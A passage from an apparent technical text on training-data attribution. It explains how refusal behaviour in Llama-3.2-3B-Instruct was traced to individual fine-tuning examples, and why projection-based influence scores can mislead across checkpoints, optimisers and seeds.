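Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, project each example's effect onto a simple model of the behaviour instead of a direction in the network's weights. They studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct decides whether to refuse a request. Using 75 features from a sparse autoencoder, each with a description such as "violent scene requests", they fitted a linear regression that predicts the log-probability of an answer beginning with "I can't":

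$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

X contains the feature activations on a set of evaluation prompts, Y contains the log-probabilities, and the 75 entries of W are the "symbolic policy". For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, the method takes one gradient step and calculates the resulting change in W, ΔW. The step can change W by altering the features (X) or the tendency to refuse (Y), and the method separates these two effects. An example's overall score is ΔW · W.

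The scores for single features can show what a training example changes in the model. Training the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent requests and refusal. It also moved a feature for describing religious and ethnic groups towards refusal, and a feature for copyright questions towards compliance.

The overall score is harder to interpret. A positive score means that an example strengthens the model's existing policy, which may make it refuse less. Many features that respond to harmful content have negative entries in W, because the original model often complied with harmful requests. If such a feature's entry rises from −3 to −2.5, refusal becomes more likely, yet the feature contributes −1.5 to the score.

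The policy is also a weak summary of the model. It correctly predicted whether the model would refuse for 67.3% of the harmful prompts in a test set, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. On a set that included harmless prompts, the figures were 69.6% and 68.0%.

The rankings were unstable on small evaluation sets. Influence scores from two overlapping sets of about 4,000 and 5,300 prompts had a rank correlation of 0.86. Habibi and colleagues then drew three sets of 2,000 harmful prompts. Across these sets, the signs of the policy's entries mostly agreed, but the five largest entries overlapped by only 25 to 67%. The difference in influence between harmful and harmless training examples changed sign, ranging from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations.

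To test the method on data selection, two of the researchers reviewed suspicious examples by hand and removed 34 of the 200 because their main effects fell on irrelevant features or pointed the wrong way. The model's accuracy at refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones was 85.0% before any fine-tuning, 79.5% after training on all 200 examples, and 84.0% after retraining without the 34. Using an automatic filter based on the overall score instead gave 80.0%. All 34 removed examples were refusals, so removing any 34 refusals might have made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests. The experiment used only one seed and did not test removing examples at random.

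### When projection misleads

Even when v is fixed, the effect of each push on behaviour changes as the model's weights change. In the toy model where f is the product of two weights, increasing the first weight by 0.1 raises f by 0.3 at (1, 3) but by only 0.1 at (3, 1). Two examples that push equally far along v can therefore change behaviour by different amounts. Luo and colleagues similarly decline to compare influence scores across checkpoints, because each score describes a small change around one particular model.

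A direction computed from the first and last weights can also miss changes that appear during training and then reverse. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tracked animal preferences throughout fine-tuning in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Some preferences rose sharply and then fell back, so an update measured at the end might contain little trace of them. A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions worked better early in training than late. With a penalty that started strong and then faded, training on mathematical reasoning raised the probability of naming the animal by an average of 0.85 percentage points instead of 3.32, while most of the improvement in mathematics remained. This suggests that early examples deserve closer attention, and scoring only at the final checkpoint could miss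 them.

Assuming plain gradient descent causes a different error when the model was trained with another optimiser. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that weight's typical gradient size, which can reverse the sign of a push. Suppose plain gradient descent would move two weights by (1, 0.1) and v points along (1, −1), so the push is positive. If typical gradients are 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, Adam's step is proportional to (0.1, 1), and the push is negative. Adam also carries part of each gradient over into later steps, so an example keeps moving the weights after its own batch. Nishida and colleagues' formula for a whole batch is exact with any optimiser, but their scores for single examples assume plain gradient descent, which Pythia's developers did not use.

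If the direction comes from a run with a different seed, every example may appear to push very little along it, because the two runs moved the weights differently. Researchers should project a run's steps onto a direction from the same run, then repeat the whole procedure with a new seed and check whether the same groups of examples score highly. Even a large total push doesn't show that the behaviour depends on it, because blocking such pushes can leave the behaviour unchanged, as in Nadaf's experiment on weight gradients.
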